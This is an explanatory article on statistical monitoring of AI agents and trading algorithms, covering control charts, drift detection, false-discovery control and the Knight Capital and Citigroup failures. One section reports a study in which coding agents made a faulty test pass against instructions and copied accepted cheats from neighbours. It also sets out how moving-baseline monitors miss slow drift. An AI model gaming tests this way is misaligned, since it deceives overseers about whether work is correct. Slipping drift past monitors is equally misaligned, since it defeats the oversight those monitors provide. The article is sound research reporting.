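*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested both kinds of baseline on five agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Each agent had its own database, which started with the answers to a different fifth of 50 questions. It could learn the rest only by asking the other agents. At every step, each agent asked another, picked at random, five questions. Forty of the 50 questions had permanent answers, and the other 10 had answers that changed during the simulation, as the answer to a question about today's weather would.

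The agents had to keep learning to do well. When they kept their old answers instead of replacing them with newer ones, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

To monitor the group, the researchers reduced its behaviour at each step to a single number:

1. They collected every agent's answers to the questions and converted each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for similar texts.
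2. They measured how much the answers differed between agents and between steps. From these differences they gave each agent a position on a line at each step, so that agents with similar answers were close together.
3. They compared the positions of all five agents across steps in the same way, which gave the whole group one position per step.

They then drew a control chart of the group's position. With a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the group soon drifted below the lower limit and caused repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning as intended. With a moving baseline of 200 steps, the group mostly stayed within the limits.

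### What a moving baseline misses

A moving baseline also adapts to faults. Helm and colleagues prove that if all readings shift by the same amount and stay there, the chart can no longer detect the shift once the new readings fill the window. The shift moves the mean by that amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate.

Suppose a fault raises the trading agent's hourly share of aggressive orders from 16% to 28%, and the chart calculates its mean and limits from the last 200 hours. The first faulty reading is six standard deviations above the mean, so it triggers an alarm immediately. After 200 hours the limits are 22% and 34%, so the faulty behaviour looks normal. If engineers then repaired the fault, the return to 16% would trigger an alarm.

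In practice the alarms stop long before the window is full, because a mixture of old and new readings has a larger standard deviation, which widens the limits. In this example, the upper limit passes 28% after 15 hours. With $k = 3$, new readings typically fall within the limits once they make up a tenth of the window, however large the jump was. Helm and colleagues' approximation for this period leaves out the growth in the standard deviation, so it overstates how long a lasting shift stays detectable. An operator who uses a moving baseline should therefore investigate the first alarms and not assume the system has recovered when the alarms stop.

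A monitor with a moving baseline can completely miss an unwanted change that is slow enough, because the baseline moves with the change. Adding up evidence over time, as CUSUM does, doesn't solve this problem if the baseline still comes from recent data.

Helm and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that such undetected changes exist for charts with a moving baseline. They also prove that a fixed baseline will almost certainly cause false alarms if legitimate learning shifts behaviour by more than $k$ standard deviations. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both allow legitimate learning and detect all harmful drift. This is plausible for monitors that use only data on the agents' behaviour, since good and bad changes can produce the same data. A moving baseline can also cause false alarms, because a sudden approved change triggers the same alarms as a sudden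 fault.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers calculated the positions from all steps together, so each position depended partly on later data that a live monitor would not have. They compared the fixed and moving baselines on a single simulated run. To repeat some of their other simulations 100 times at low cost, they replaced the language model with a simple lookup of stored answers, which behaved similarly when they compared the two. Their proofs assume that readings are independent and have the same distribution while nothing is wrong. They acknowledge that their data violate this assumption, so the false-alarm rate of 0.27% does not apply to their chart.

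### Changing the reference only after approval

An operator can avoid a moving baseline by replacing the reference only when engineers approve a new version of the agent. If the approved version's action probabilities are available, the monitor can use the likelihood-ratio test and restart it with each update. The limit on false alarms then applies to each version separately. With a 1% limit per version, the chance of at least one false alarm across the original and ten updates is at most 11%.

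An agent that learns after every decision has no fixed version to approve, so the operator can approve its learning rule instead. The probabilities for the likelihood-ratio test then come from an approved copy of the software that learns from the same data as the agent. The test remains valid because these probabilities may depend on all earlier events. An alarm means the agent is no longer learning and acting in the approved way. The test would miss an agent that followed the approved rule but learned something harmful from bad data.

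The approvals themselves can also allow a gradual decline. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, and simulates it in software that classifies patients as sick or healthy. An update was acceptable if it improved either the share of sick patients identified or the share of healthy patients cleared, and worsened neither by more than 5 percentage points. In one simulation, updates alternated between lowering the first measure by 2.5 points while raising the second by 1.25, and doing the reverse. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

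Comparing every update with the original version limits the total decline, but it allows an update much worse than the best version so far. In another simulation, performance under this rule varied widely. To control the decline, Feng and colleagues required each update to be acceptable compared with all previously approved versions. Their procedure limits the expected number of bad approvals over a chosen period. In the simulations, this limit was 0.2.

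The procedure needs new data with correct diagnoses, and its guarantee assumes that the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also names this as a limitation. If different versions perform best at different times, it is hard to define a bad approval, because a version that looks worse now may perform better later. This is a serious problem for interacting agents, since an update to one changes the conditions for the others.

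### Testing for harm instead of change

An operator may care less about whether an agent's behaviour has changed than whether it now causes more harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test for this. The operator defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each decision, and the risk is the expected loss. For a driverless car, the loss might be 1 if a merge ends in hard braking and 0 otherwise.

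Before release, the operator uses a sample of known outcomes to calculate an upper bound $U$ on the normal risk. During operation, the monitor calculates a lower bound $L_t$ on the current risk that is valid at all times. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase in risk that the operator will tolerate. If the risk never rises by more than this, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen limit.

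In one of the paper's simulations, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated risk with a reference sample of 1,000 cases. If a car company had the same uncertainty, a normal hard-braking rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the current rate would have to exceed 17.5% to trigger an alarm. A rise to 16% would exceed the company's tolerance but would probably never trigger one. A larger reference sample would reduce this gap.

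The test can ignore changes that look serious but do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a neural network altered images of handwritten digits. The only alteration that consistently caused a harmful rise in errors was moving the digits within the image, which would probably look the mildest to a person.

The guarantee also holds if conditions keep changing, but the test then tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose a car brakes hard in 10% of its first 10,000 merges, and the rate then rises to 30%. The average reaches 17.5% only after another 6,000 merges. Starting a new test at every observation shortens this delay, with the same increase in false alarms as in the Shiryaev–Roberts method. Larger increases in risk also take less time to detect, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows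 for a related method.

Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that the loss has a known maximum and that observations are independent. Financial losses may have no natural maximum, although a firm could treat every loss above a certain amount as equally bad. Independence is doubtful when several cars are in the same traffic jam or when an agent learns from its earlier decisions.

A harm test also does not identify the cause. Hard braking may become more common in snow even if every car follows its intended policy. Conversely, an agent may break a rule many times before any harm occurs.

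The test needs the true outcomes of at least some decisions, though they may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number required by adding outcomes estimated by another model. The method uses a small number of true outcomes to measure and correct that model's average error, so the guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. One experiment monitored a question-answering language model, with a 25% limit on false alarms. Each step included one case with a true outcome and 15 without. The average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, while a monitor that used only true outcomes raised one at about step 530.

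Some methods use no true labels, but Zhang and colleagues note that these methods' guarantees depend on assumptions that are difficult to check. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose label-free measures of how prompts and responses influence each other, but have not yet tested whether changes in these measures can reliably detect faults.

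### Adjusting the reference to new conditions

Conformal test martingales compare new behaviour with past data without assuming a particular distribution. The monitor scores how unusual each reading is. It then calculates a p-value, which is the share of readings so far, including the new one, that score at least as high, and breaks ties at random. If the readings are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

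The monitor bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. A bet on small p-values might multiply the monitor's wealth by $1.5 - p$, which is 1.45 for a p-value of 0.05 and 0.55 for a p-value of 0.95. If the p-values are evenly spread, this factor averages 1, so Ville's inequality again limits false alarms.

This test raises an alarm for any change, including a harmless change in conditions. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts it by weighting past readings differently. In the trading example, volatile markets rise from 20% to 60% of decisions, so each past reading from a volatile market would count three times as much as before, and each one from a calm market half as much. If the agent's policy is unchanged, its new orders will look normal, and the operator doesn't have to state the policy's probabilities.

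The weighted test is designed to raise an alarm if the relationship between situations and outcomes changes, or if the new situations are too different from the past for weighting to work. A separate test monitors only the situations. If only the weighted test raises an alarm, the relationship has probably changed. If both raise alarms, Prinster and colleagues attribute the problem to extreme new conditions. That diagnosis could mislead an operator if an agent's policy failed on the same day the market became unusually volatile.

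The table compares the weighted test with risk tests from Podkopaev and Ramdas on three data sets in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed. It gives the average number of readings between the change and the alarm.

| Data set | Weighted test, 1% limit on any false alarm | Risk test, same limit | Weighted test, average run length of 20,000 | Risk test, same run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
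| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The weighted test was much faster when both methods had to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With a limit on the average run length, the difference was small on two of the data sets. The methods also differ in what they detect, because the weighted test can respond to a change that does not increase the risk.

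The weighted test needs reference data, and monitoring a prediction model also requires the true outcomes. For an agent's policy, the agent's own actions can serve as the outcomes, so they need no separate labelling. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the weights are exactly right, but in practice the monitor has to estimate them. Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of estimation errors, and applications to AI agents, to future work.

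The paper's general theorem allows each new reading to depend on which readings came before, but not on their order, so it does not cover an agent that gives more weight to recent experience. Early versions of the paper omitted this necessary condition. In the practical version of the test, the null hypothesis is that the relationship between situations and outcomes stays fixed, so approved learning would eventually cause an alarm even with perfect weights.

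Xie suggests that after a major change in behaviour or conditions, operators may have to suspend the old guarantees and build new ones. Building new guarantees requires fresh reference data, and someone has to check that the agent is behaving as intended while the monitor collects that data.

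## What can an alarm say when many agents are watched at once?

A company that runs a hundred trading programs needs a monitor for each, and every monitor adds a risk of a false alarm. If each monitor has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the programs act independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6% with ten programs and 63% with a hundred. Alarms are also harder to interpret in a group, because the agent that triggers an alarm may only be reacting to a change in another agent.

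### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the hypotheses tested. To keep it below $\alpha$ for $K$ agents, an operator can divide $\alpha$ equally among them, as the payoff test did among its four processes. This raises the alarm threshold from $1/\alpha$ to $K/\alpha$. It works even if the agents influence one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

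The table applies this to the order-placement example, in which an agent places 20% rather than 10% of its orders aggressively from the start. The overall limit on false alarms is 1%.

| Agents | Threshold for each agent | Average delay at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 119 decisions |
| 10 | 1,000 | 171 decisions |
| 100 | 10,000 | 223 decisions |
| 1,000,000 | 100 million | 430 decisions |

Monitoring ten times as many agents adds only about 52 decisions to the bound, the same as making the limit for a single agent ten times stricter. But if each agent makes one decision a day, going from one agent to a hundred adds more than three months.

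### Limiting the share of false alarms

If many agents depart from their policies at the same time, an operator may accept a few wrong flags in order to find the agents that have departed sooner. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged agents that were following their policies. If the monitor flags 20 agents and one of them was following its policy, the share is 5%. If it flags no agents, the share counts as zero.

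Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted a standard method for limiting this rate, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to e-values. Their version, e-BH, has four steps:

1. Sort the $K$ agents by their evidence, from largest to smallest.
2. For each rank $r$, calculate the threshold $K/(\alpha r)$.
3. Find the lowest-ranked agent whose evidence reaches the threshold for its rank.
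4. Flag that agent and every agent above it.

Here is an invented example with ten agents and a limit of 10%.

| Rank | Evidence | Threshold | Reaches it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 | No |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | No |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 28 | 25 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | No |
| 6 to 10 | Below 5 | 16.7 to 10 | No |

The procedure flags the top four agents, including the two that miss the thresholds for their own ranks. Under a family-wise error limit of 10%, an agent would need evidence of at least 100 to be flagged, and none has that much.

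The proof that e-BH limits the false discovery rate is short. Suppose the procedure flags $R$ agents. Each of them has evidence $E$ of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, which is the same as saying that $1/R$ is at most $\alpha E/K$. Every wrongly flagged agent adds $1/R$ to the false share, so

$$\text{false share} \le \sum_{\text{compliant agents}} \frac{\alpha E}{K}$$

A compliant agent's evidence averages at most 1, so each contributes at most $\alpha/K$ on average, and all $K$ together contribute at most $\alpha$. These averages add whether or not the agents are independent.

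*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below the limit, so the procedure misses some departures it could have flagged.

Gauthier and colleagues apply e-BH after every round and stop at the first flag. Reviewers found a mistake in their original procedure, so the published version stops all the evidence processes at the same time. With equal weights, this procedure never detects a departure later than the family-wise rule with the same $\alpha$, because e-BH also flags any agent whose evidence reaches $K/\alpha$.

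The guarantee applies to the list of flags at the time of the report. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that their guarantees need not cover a list of all past flags. If a dashboard keeps showing warnings after the evidence for them has fallen, a larger share of the warnings it shows may therefore be false.

### The conflict with average run length

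CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts monitors catch late changes quickly because they keep restarting, but they eventually raise a false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that any procedure with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of one if the operator reports at the first alarm.

To see why, suppose no agent ever departs from its intended strategy. If the average run length is finite, an alarm is certain to come eventually. Every flag in that alarm is false, so the false share is 100%. A higher threshold delays the alarm but does not change the share.

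Whether most alarms are false in practice also depends on how often real departures happen. Suppose a group of monitors raises a false alarm every 100 days on average and catches every real departure. If real departures happen every 10 days, about 1 alarm in 11 is false. If they happen every 1,000 days, about 10 in 11 are false. The average run length between false alarms is 100 days in both cases, so an operator who knows only that figure cannot tell what share of alarms are false.

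Limiting the false discovery rate at each fixed time does not solve the problem either. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 unchanging data streams for 400 observations each and applied an earlier method that limits the rate to 5% at any time chosen in advance. The rate was about 5% at observations 100, 200 and 400, but 91% when they reported at the first flag, because different false flags came up at different times.

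One solution is to fix the gambler's total stake across all possible starting times, as in the method with unequal stakes described earlier. The false discovery rate then stays below its limit whenever the operator reports, but late changes take longer to detect. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes the same drawback in methods whose thresholds rise over time.

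Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a less strict measure, error over patience, which divides the error by the expected monitoring time:

$$\frac{\text{false discovery rate at the report}}{\text{expected number of observations until the report}} \le \alpha$$

The limit must hold for every pattern of departures and every rule for choosing when to report, provided the expected time until the report is finite. Applying e-BH to Shiryaev–Roberts evidence meets this requirement. An operator who will report within $H$ observations and wants a false discovery rate of at most $q$ sets $\alpha = q/H$.

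Suppose a firm monitors 100 trading agents for a session of 10,000 decisions each and wants a false discovery rate of at most 5%. It sets $\alpha$ to 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005, so the threshold for rank $r$ is 20 million divided by $r$. In the order example, if only one agent departs, its evidence reaches 20 million after at most 394 decisions on average, no matter when it departs. If 20 agents depart, the evidence each one needs can fall to 1 million, which takes at most 327 decisions on average.

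In another simulation, Dandapanthula and Ramdas again monitored 100 streams for 400 observations. At observation 101, the averages of either 10 or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation. The last two columns give the average number of observations the monitor needed after the change to flag 80% of the changed streams.

| Method | Any false alarm when nothing changed | 10 streams change | 50 streams change |
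|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors, not adjusted for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| One higher threshold for every stream | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| e-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |

Without an adjustment, the monitors raised a false alarm in almost every run. A single higher threshold solved this but made detection much slower. When half the streams changed, e-BH avoided a large part of that delay.

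The limit on the firm's false discovery rate rises with monitoring time. It would be 10% if the firm kept the same thresholds for an expected 20,000 decisions per agent. The limit applies to the average over many reports, so any single report may contain a larger share of false flags.

An operator who would stop the whole system for any departure does not need to know which agents have departed. The monitor can then average all the agents' evidence and raise a single alarm. In the example with ten agents, the average is about 19, above the threshold of 10 for a joint test with a 10% limit. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, methods that only detected a change somewhere were usually faster than those that also identified the changed streams.

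### Five players depart and fifteen get flagged

Gauthier and colleagues tested their payoff test on a game of rock-paper-scissors with 20 players. In each round, every player chooses one action and plays it against the other 19. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the player's payoff is the average score across these 19 matchups. Fifteen compliant players choose each action a third of the time. The other five choose rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each.

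The monitor tests whether each player could gain by always playing rock, always paper or always scissors, which makes 60 hypotheses. The researchers ran 200 trials of 3,000 rounds with a bet of 0.05 and a lenient error limit of 20%. The family-wise threshold was 60/0.2 = 300. Under e-BH, the threshold falls to 20 if 15 hypotheses reach it together.

Another version of the monitor screened the hypotheses first. It used the first 50 rounds to pick the ten that looked most like real missed gains, then tested only those on later rounds. This lowers the family-wise threshold to 50. Screening does not bias the test, because the rounds are independent and the monitor does not reuse the selection data for testing, but it may discard a real departure. The table gives the average number of rounds until detection.

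| | All 60 hypotheses | Ten hypotheses after screening |
|---|---|---|
| **Family-wise error rate** | 2,025 | 1,438 |
| **False discovery rate** | 1,248 | 802 |

Most of the flags fell on the 15 compliant players because they missed a larger gain than the biased players did, so the evidence against them grew faster. A compliant player meets all five biased players, so its opponents play rock about 40% of the time. It earns 0.5 on average but would earn 0.553 by always playing paper. A biased player also earns 0.5, but it meets only four other biased players, so it would earn just 0.542 by always playing paper.

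These flags are correct for an equilibrium test but misleading about who caused the problem, as at the merge, where one car was flagged because the other had started driving more timidly. If an engineer responded by making all 15 flagged players always play paper, the players would abandon their intended policy, and scissors would become the profitable choice.

A test of each player's policy gives a very different result if the operator knows that everyone should play each action a third of the time. Each play of rock multiplies the evidence for overplaying rock by 0.6/(1/3) = 1.8, and each play of another action multiplies it by 0.6. With 20 players and the same 20% limit, the threshold is 100, and a biased player reaches it after at most 35 rounds on average. If the operator does not know which action a player might favour and the monitor divides its stake equally among the three, the bound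 on this average rises to 42 rounds. The evidence against a compliant player tends to shrink, however its opponents play.

The policy test is faster here because it measures the change in behaviour directly, while the payoff test has to detect a missed gain of about 0.05 per round. An operator can use the payoff test to find out whether the agents' incentives have changed, and the policy test to find out which agents changed their behaviour. The policy test does not establish fault, since a player might overplay rock because of a bad update that someone else installed.

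### When agents copy a departure

A departure from the intended strategy can spread between agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 AI agents that write software. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer.

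For one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent had six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The other 191 agents ran on the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna and could see the code their neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In some networks, the honest agents also posted warnings that the test was faulty.

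Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 agents per network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That comparison alone does not prove copying, because neighbours might cheat for a shared reason. Experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw provide stronger evidence. When a shared record contained one cheat that the system had accepted, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% for the model gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. How far cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the model, and Vaid studied only programming problems with a faulty test. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second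 problem, none of them cheated.

A monitor that checked every agent's code would be right to flag all 57 cheating agents, but the flags would not show where the cheating began. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so the planted agent was not the only source. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. To trace a departure, an operator needs to know what each agent did and what it had seen beforehand. The operator could then run the agent repeatedly on the same task, with and without its neighbours' code, to see how much that code influenced it.

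The monitor also has to be fast. A statistical test that needs 100 observations from each agent would be far too slow to catch a cheat that spreads in three rounds. Here the rule is a hard limit, so checking the submitted code can catch the first violation.

Catching a cheat does not necessarily stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better and held the cheating rate in the networks at 12% after three rounds. They worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 82% of agents still cheated after such a warning, compared with 20% when the record did not say whether the system had accepted the cheat. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

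### Which guarantees survive dependence

An agent that copies another's departure has itself departed from its policy, so an alarm about it is correct. But monitors can raise false alarms together when every agent follows its policy. Suppose 100 copies of a trading program see the same market and use the same random numbers. They place identical orders and so produce identical evidence. If that evidence reaches the threshold by chance, all 100 monitors raise a false alarm at once. An operator who treated these as 100 independent confirmations would greatly overestimate the evidence for a departure.

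For the same reason, a monitor cannot always multiply the evidence from different agents. Averaging the evidence is always valid, as Wang and Ramdas note. If two copies of the same program each have evidence of 20, their combined evidence is 20, not 400.

The e-BH limit still holds for such agents. Wang and Ramdas give the example of a researcher looking for skilful traders among many. A trader without skill makes no profit on average, so the product of the monthly returns is an e-value, even though all the traders depend on the same market. The original Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires its p-values to be independent or positively related in a particular way. Otherwise, its false discovery rate can be up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$ times the chosen limit for $K$ agents, or about 5.2 times for 100 agents.

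Another problem arises if one agent's record reveals what another agent will do next. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) illustrates this with a fair coin. Each head multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and each tail by 0.5, so the bet is fair. But a second record shows every toss one step early. A gambler who sees it stops after the first toss if the next will be tails, and otherwise plays one more round. The four equally likely outcomes leave evidence of 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1 for a valid e-value.

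Two trading agents could create the same problem if they used the same random numbers and one ran a step ahead. Logs that arrive out of order could also cause it. The table shows what happens to each guarantee.

| Guarantee | Agents' actions are related within a round | One record reveals another agent's future |
|---|---|---|
| Family-wise limit with threshold $K/\alpha$ | Holds | Holds |
| e-BH at a time fixed in advance | Holds | Holds |
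| e-BH at a time chosen from the data | Holds | Rate may exceed the limit by a factor of up to about $\ln K$ |

The family-wise limit holds however the stopping time is chosen, because Ville's inequality covers the highest level the evidence ever reaches. The e-BH guarantee at a time chosen from the data requires that each compliant agent still act with its policy's probabilities given all the agents' records so far. The error-over-patience guarantee has a similar condition.

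If an operator cannot be sure of this, Wang and colleagues recommend reducing the evidence. One valid formula takes the square root of the highest level the evidence has reached and subtracts 1. The original evidence must then reach 10,201 to count as 100, which raises the delay bound for one agent in the order example from 119 decisions to about 223. The delay is shorter if the operator instead gives every agent its own random numbers and has the monitor process events in the order they happened.

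## How are trading algorithms watched in real time, and where has this failed?

Trading firms control their algorithms mainly with fixed limits, many of which the law requires. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 both had expensive failures in which the departure from intended trading was not statistically hard to detect. The failures happened because limits were missing or badly set and staff did not act on warnings.

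### Checks before, during and after a trade

In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which regulators usually call RTS 6, sets out what investment firms must do if they trade with algorithms. The checks it requires begin before an order leaves the firm and continue into the next trading day.

Automated pre-trade controls must block an order if its price, value or size is outside the firm's limits. The firm must also limit how many messages it sends to an exchange, since a faulty program can flood the exchange with new and cancelled orders. Another control counts how many times a strategy has run and, after a set number, disables the trading system until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

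While the algorithms are trading, both the trader in charge and a separate risk control function must monitor them in real time. The risk control function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions, because a trader has a reason to leave a profitable algorithm running. The monitoring system must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way.

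In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, so that staff can cancel only the faulty ones.

After a trade, the firm must compare its own records with those of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, in real time if they supply data in real time. This reconciliation can reveal trades that the firm's systems missed or recorded wrongly.

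Finally, a surveillance system searches all the firm's orders and trades for signs of market manipulation. It can be slower than the other checks: its alerts are due at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The firm must review at least once a year how well the system avoids false alarms and missed cases, but the regulation sets no numerical limit on either.

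### American rules and recent findings in Europe

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that ended the SEC's case against Knight, summarises the rule's requirements. Brokers with access to an exchange must have controls that prevent erroneous orders and any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. European firms must also assess themselves every year, and their senior management must approve the resulting report.

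The UK kept the European regulation after leaving the EU, and its version of Article 16, *Real-time monitoring*, has the same five-second deadline. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British markets, published *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which checked firms against these requirements. The review covered ten firms, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*. It found better governance than in 2018 but material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and surveillance for market abuse. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required attestations from two firms to ensure progress.

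In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published non-binding guidance for national regulators, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It followed a 2024 review that found most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because of a fault in its order router. This program split each customer's order, the parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges.

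The router included a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders however many shares it had already bought or sold.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August with the flag set, the eighth server ran Power Peg.

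Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Over about 45 minutes, while processing 212 small customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. It traded more than 397 million shares, an average of 1.9 million for each customer order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

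Senior staff saw a large position building in an internal account with a $2 million limit. If the position grew at an even pace, it passed this limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too.

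Several simple measures could have prevented the loss. The SEC lists having a second person check the installation and having a procedure for acting on the emails. Once the market had opened, the most direct safeguard would have been to compare the shares traded for each parent order with the size of that order, and block further child orders once the parent order was complete. Another part of Knight's system had already detected that the orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information. A firm-wide capital limit that blocked new orders would have been less precise, but it would have stopped the position from growing to billions of dollars.

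ESMA now advises firms to apply limits to parent orders as well as child orders, and to track the cumulative total of the child orders in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test after the market reopened. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

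### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup's London broker, the algorithm worked as designed, but a trader entered the wrong order. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. This created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

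The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order got past one check after another:

1. The trader looked at a field that should have shown the order's value. The price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and showed −58,000,000. This was the number the trader expected to see.
2. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked to override all the soft blocks, which are warnings a trader may dismiss.
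3. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the order. They applied to each stock separately, so the rest went ahead.
4. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The trading system rejected another seven orders and passed the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. Between 8:56 and 9:10 the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The trader noticed at 9:07 that the desk's risk exposure was wrong and cancelled the order at 9:10, but Citigroup still lost $48 million.

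Within about six seconds the system generated 284 alerts for unusually large orders, and it later suspended many of the orders automatically. However, the team that usually watched for these alerts was on leave and had handed over to another desk. Staff there were answering clients' questions about the fall in the market, and they telephoned colleagues and checked the news to find the cause. They did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own order until after the trader had cancelled it.

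A second team was monitoring for disorderly trading. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The team emailed the desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation.

A hard block on the total value of the order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in May 2022. The London order was 111 times that limit, but Citigroup had never installed the block in London. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large financial firms in the UK, also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately without following an order through all of them. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

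ESMA's guidance addresses both weaknesses in the warnings. ESMA says traders should not be able to override a hard block themselves, even with another person's consent, without a thorough review of the limit. For soft blocks, it recommends that the trader have to take an active step, such as retyping the order, and that repeated warnings also alert the monitoring staff.

### What fixed limits do not catch

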